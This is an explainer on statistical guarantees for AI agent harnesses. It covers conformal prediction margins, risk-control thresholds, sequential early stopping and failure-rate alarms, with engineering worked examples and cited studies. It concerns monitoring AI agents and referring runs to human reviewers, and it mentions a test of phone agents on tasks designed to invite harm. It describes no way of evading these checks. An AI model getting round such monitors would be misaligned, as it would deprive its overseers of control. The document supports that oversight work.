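Conformal prediction puts a margin around a result. The rule in *Consilience* (2026) is to round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k and use the k-th smallest past error as the margin, where n is the number of past cases and α is the allowed miss rate. Suppose an engineer has independently recalculated the deflections of 19 designs and recorded how far off the agent's figure was in each case. With α = 10%, k is 18, so if the 18th smallest error is 1.4 mm, the harness uses that as its margin. It would accept a design with a deflection of 20.6 mm, because adding the margin gives 22.0 mm, which is within the 24 mm limit. It would refer a design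 with 23.1 mm to an engineer, because adding the margin gives 24.5 mm.

The guarantee requires the 19 old designs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 was equally likely. If they are, there is at least a 90% chance that the new error is at most 1.4 mm. This probability is an average over all the sets of old and new designs that the firm might have drawn, so it can be lower for one type of structure or for designs close to the limit.

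Conformal risk control sets a threshold for accepting whole runs. Each run receives a risk score, perhaps from a model that looks for unsupported assumptions, and the harness accepts runs with a score at or below the threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

(1 + number of past runs accepted and wrong) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a firm has 99 past designs, 19 of them wrong, and sets α at 5%.

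| Highest score accepted | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Left side of the rule | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.2 | 58 | 4 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.3 | 70 | 7 | 0.08 | no |
| 1.0 | 99 | 19 | 0.20 | no |

The harness sets the cutoff at 0.2 and sends designs with higher scores to an engineer. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance that the next design is both accepted and wrong is at most 5%, on average over the possible sets of cases. The rule does not limit the share of accepted designs that are wrong. In the example, that share is 4 out of 58, or 7%.

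The two quantities are easy to confuse. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to agents that operate phones. It describes a 1% budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but its formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, the harm rate was 4.4% with CORA's system and 3.6% with the unprotected AutoGLM agent. CORA's system responded correctly on 79.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM.

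The score should cover the whole run. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines risk scores for the agent's searches, tool calls and final answer into one score per run. The method allows steps within a run to depend on one another, provided that complete runs are exchangeable. One experiment tested it on finding passages that support an answer, after making the search harder. With a threshold based only on the final answer, 31.7% of runs were accepted and wrong, against a target of 8%. A threshold based on the whole run reduced this to almost none, but the system did not accept 69% of runs, up from 45%. The agent was simulated, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a real one would need help.

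No threshold can make a poor agent useful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much work a harness must hold back. If a share μ of all results is wrong and at most a share α of the accepted ones may be, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 20% of results are wrong and the limit is 5% among accepted results, about 16% of all results must be held back, even if the risk score ranks every result perfectly. Kotte tested six open models on question answering, classification and data extraction. For error targets below 20%, the most successful method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

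Gan and colleagues aimed to limit the share of errors among the runs that a language model judged without human help. With that limit at 10%, their small trained judge could decide 30% of the runs in a customer-service dataset and 59% in a web-task dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol could decide 70% of the web runs but none of the customer-service runs. No judge could decide any runs in a code-repair dataset, because the outcome depended on tests missing from the run records. Nearly all these decisions were rejections, and the method could rarely certify automatic acceptance, which an engineering firm would want most.

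### Stopping a run early

A harness can save time by stopping a run that is going wrong, but checking more often raises the risk of stopping a good one. If each check has a 5% chance of stopping a good run and the harness checks after each of 20 steps, a good run has about a 64% chance of being stopped, assuming the checks are independent.

Sequential testing avoids this by accumulating evidence. The harness keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies the total by the probability of the latest observation in runs that fail, divided by its probability in runs that succeed. It stops the run when the total reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of stopping a good run to α, however many steps the run has.

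Suppose a check gives a warning at 30% of steps in runs that fail and 10% of steps in runs that succeed, independently at each step. A warning multiplies the total by 3, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With α = 10%, the run stops when the total reaches 10.

| Step | Warning? | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.0 |
| 2 | no | 2.3 |
| 3 | yes | 7.0 |
| 4 | yes | 21.0 (stop) |

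Real observations depend on one another, and their probabilities are unknown. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the ratios from past runs and sets the stopping threshold from the successful ones. Limiting false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 successful runs, the same number as for a failure-free test at 10%. In practice, a few hundred past runs worked well.

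The tests of the method covered six sets of mathematics problems and general questions, and used models that are now old. With false alarms limited to 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs on one set of questions and stopped 31% of good ones. The checker's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of good ones. On one set of mathematics problems, early stopping cut the text the model generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Early stopping makes more sense when each further step needs hours of solver time. A run that the test does not stop still needs the usual checks, because the method limits false alarms, not missed failures.

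The same arithmetic can monitor an agent over many jobs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm for a rising failure rate. In a simplified version, a firm that accepts a 1% failure rate and wants to detect 5% starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by 0.96 after each success. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, which happens, for example, if a third failure occurs within the first 47 jobs. The 5% limit holds even if the jobs aren't independent, as long as the chance of failure on each one, given everything before it, is at most 1%. The firm can only count failures it discovers, so the alarm depends on regular audits.

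### How agent workflows break the assumptions

An error limit set from repeated attempts at the same tasks may not hold for new tasks, because the two kinds of attempt are not statistically exchangeable. In one collection with eight runs per task, Gan and colleagues found that a standard method certified automatic decisions on 98% of runs with an error rate of at most 20%. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of samples, well above the guaranteed maximum of 5%. Their own method resamples whole tasks when setting the threshold for automatic decisions. A firm can likewise resample whole projects, so that ten beams from one building don't count as ten separate cases.

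An agent's work also changes the conditions for its later work. A wrong load affects every later step, and an agent that remembers earlier jobs may behave differently on the next one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that applying conformal prediction to each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a miss, the chances add up to 100%, so in the worst case every run could contain a miss. The harness cannot detect these misses while the agent is working. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) recommends a separate rule for when to ask a person, such as stopping whenever more than one answer remains plausible.

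The guarantee fails on new kinds of work even when the agent stays the same. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the thresholds missed their risk target in 14 of 16 cases. A firm that has set its threshold using beams should therefore send every frame to an engineer until it has enough frames with known outcomes to set a new threshold.

The average error rate can be low even when the error rate on the most important inputs is high. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show that if a critical type of input makes up 12% of all inputs, a 1% limit on the average error rate allows about 8% of the critical ones to be wrong. They set a separate threshold for each type. The smallest limit that n past cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit on wrong loads needs at least 99 load entries that someone has checked against a brief.

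All these methods also assume that the labels on past cases are right. *Conf-Gen* (2026) selects runs of a web agent so that at least one succeeds with a chosen probability, but a language model labels the runs as successes or failures, so the guarantee covers only success as labelled by that model. An engineering firm would have the same problem if it labelled past designs with its deflection check instead of comparing their loads and supports with the briefs.
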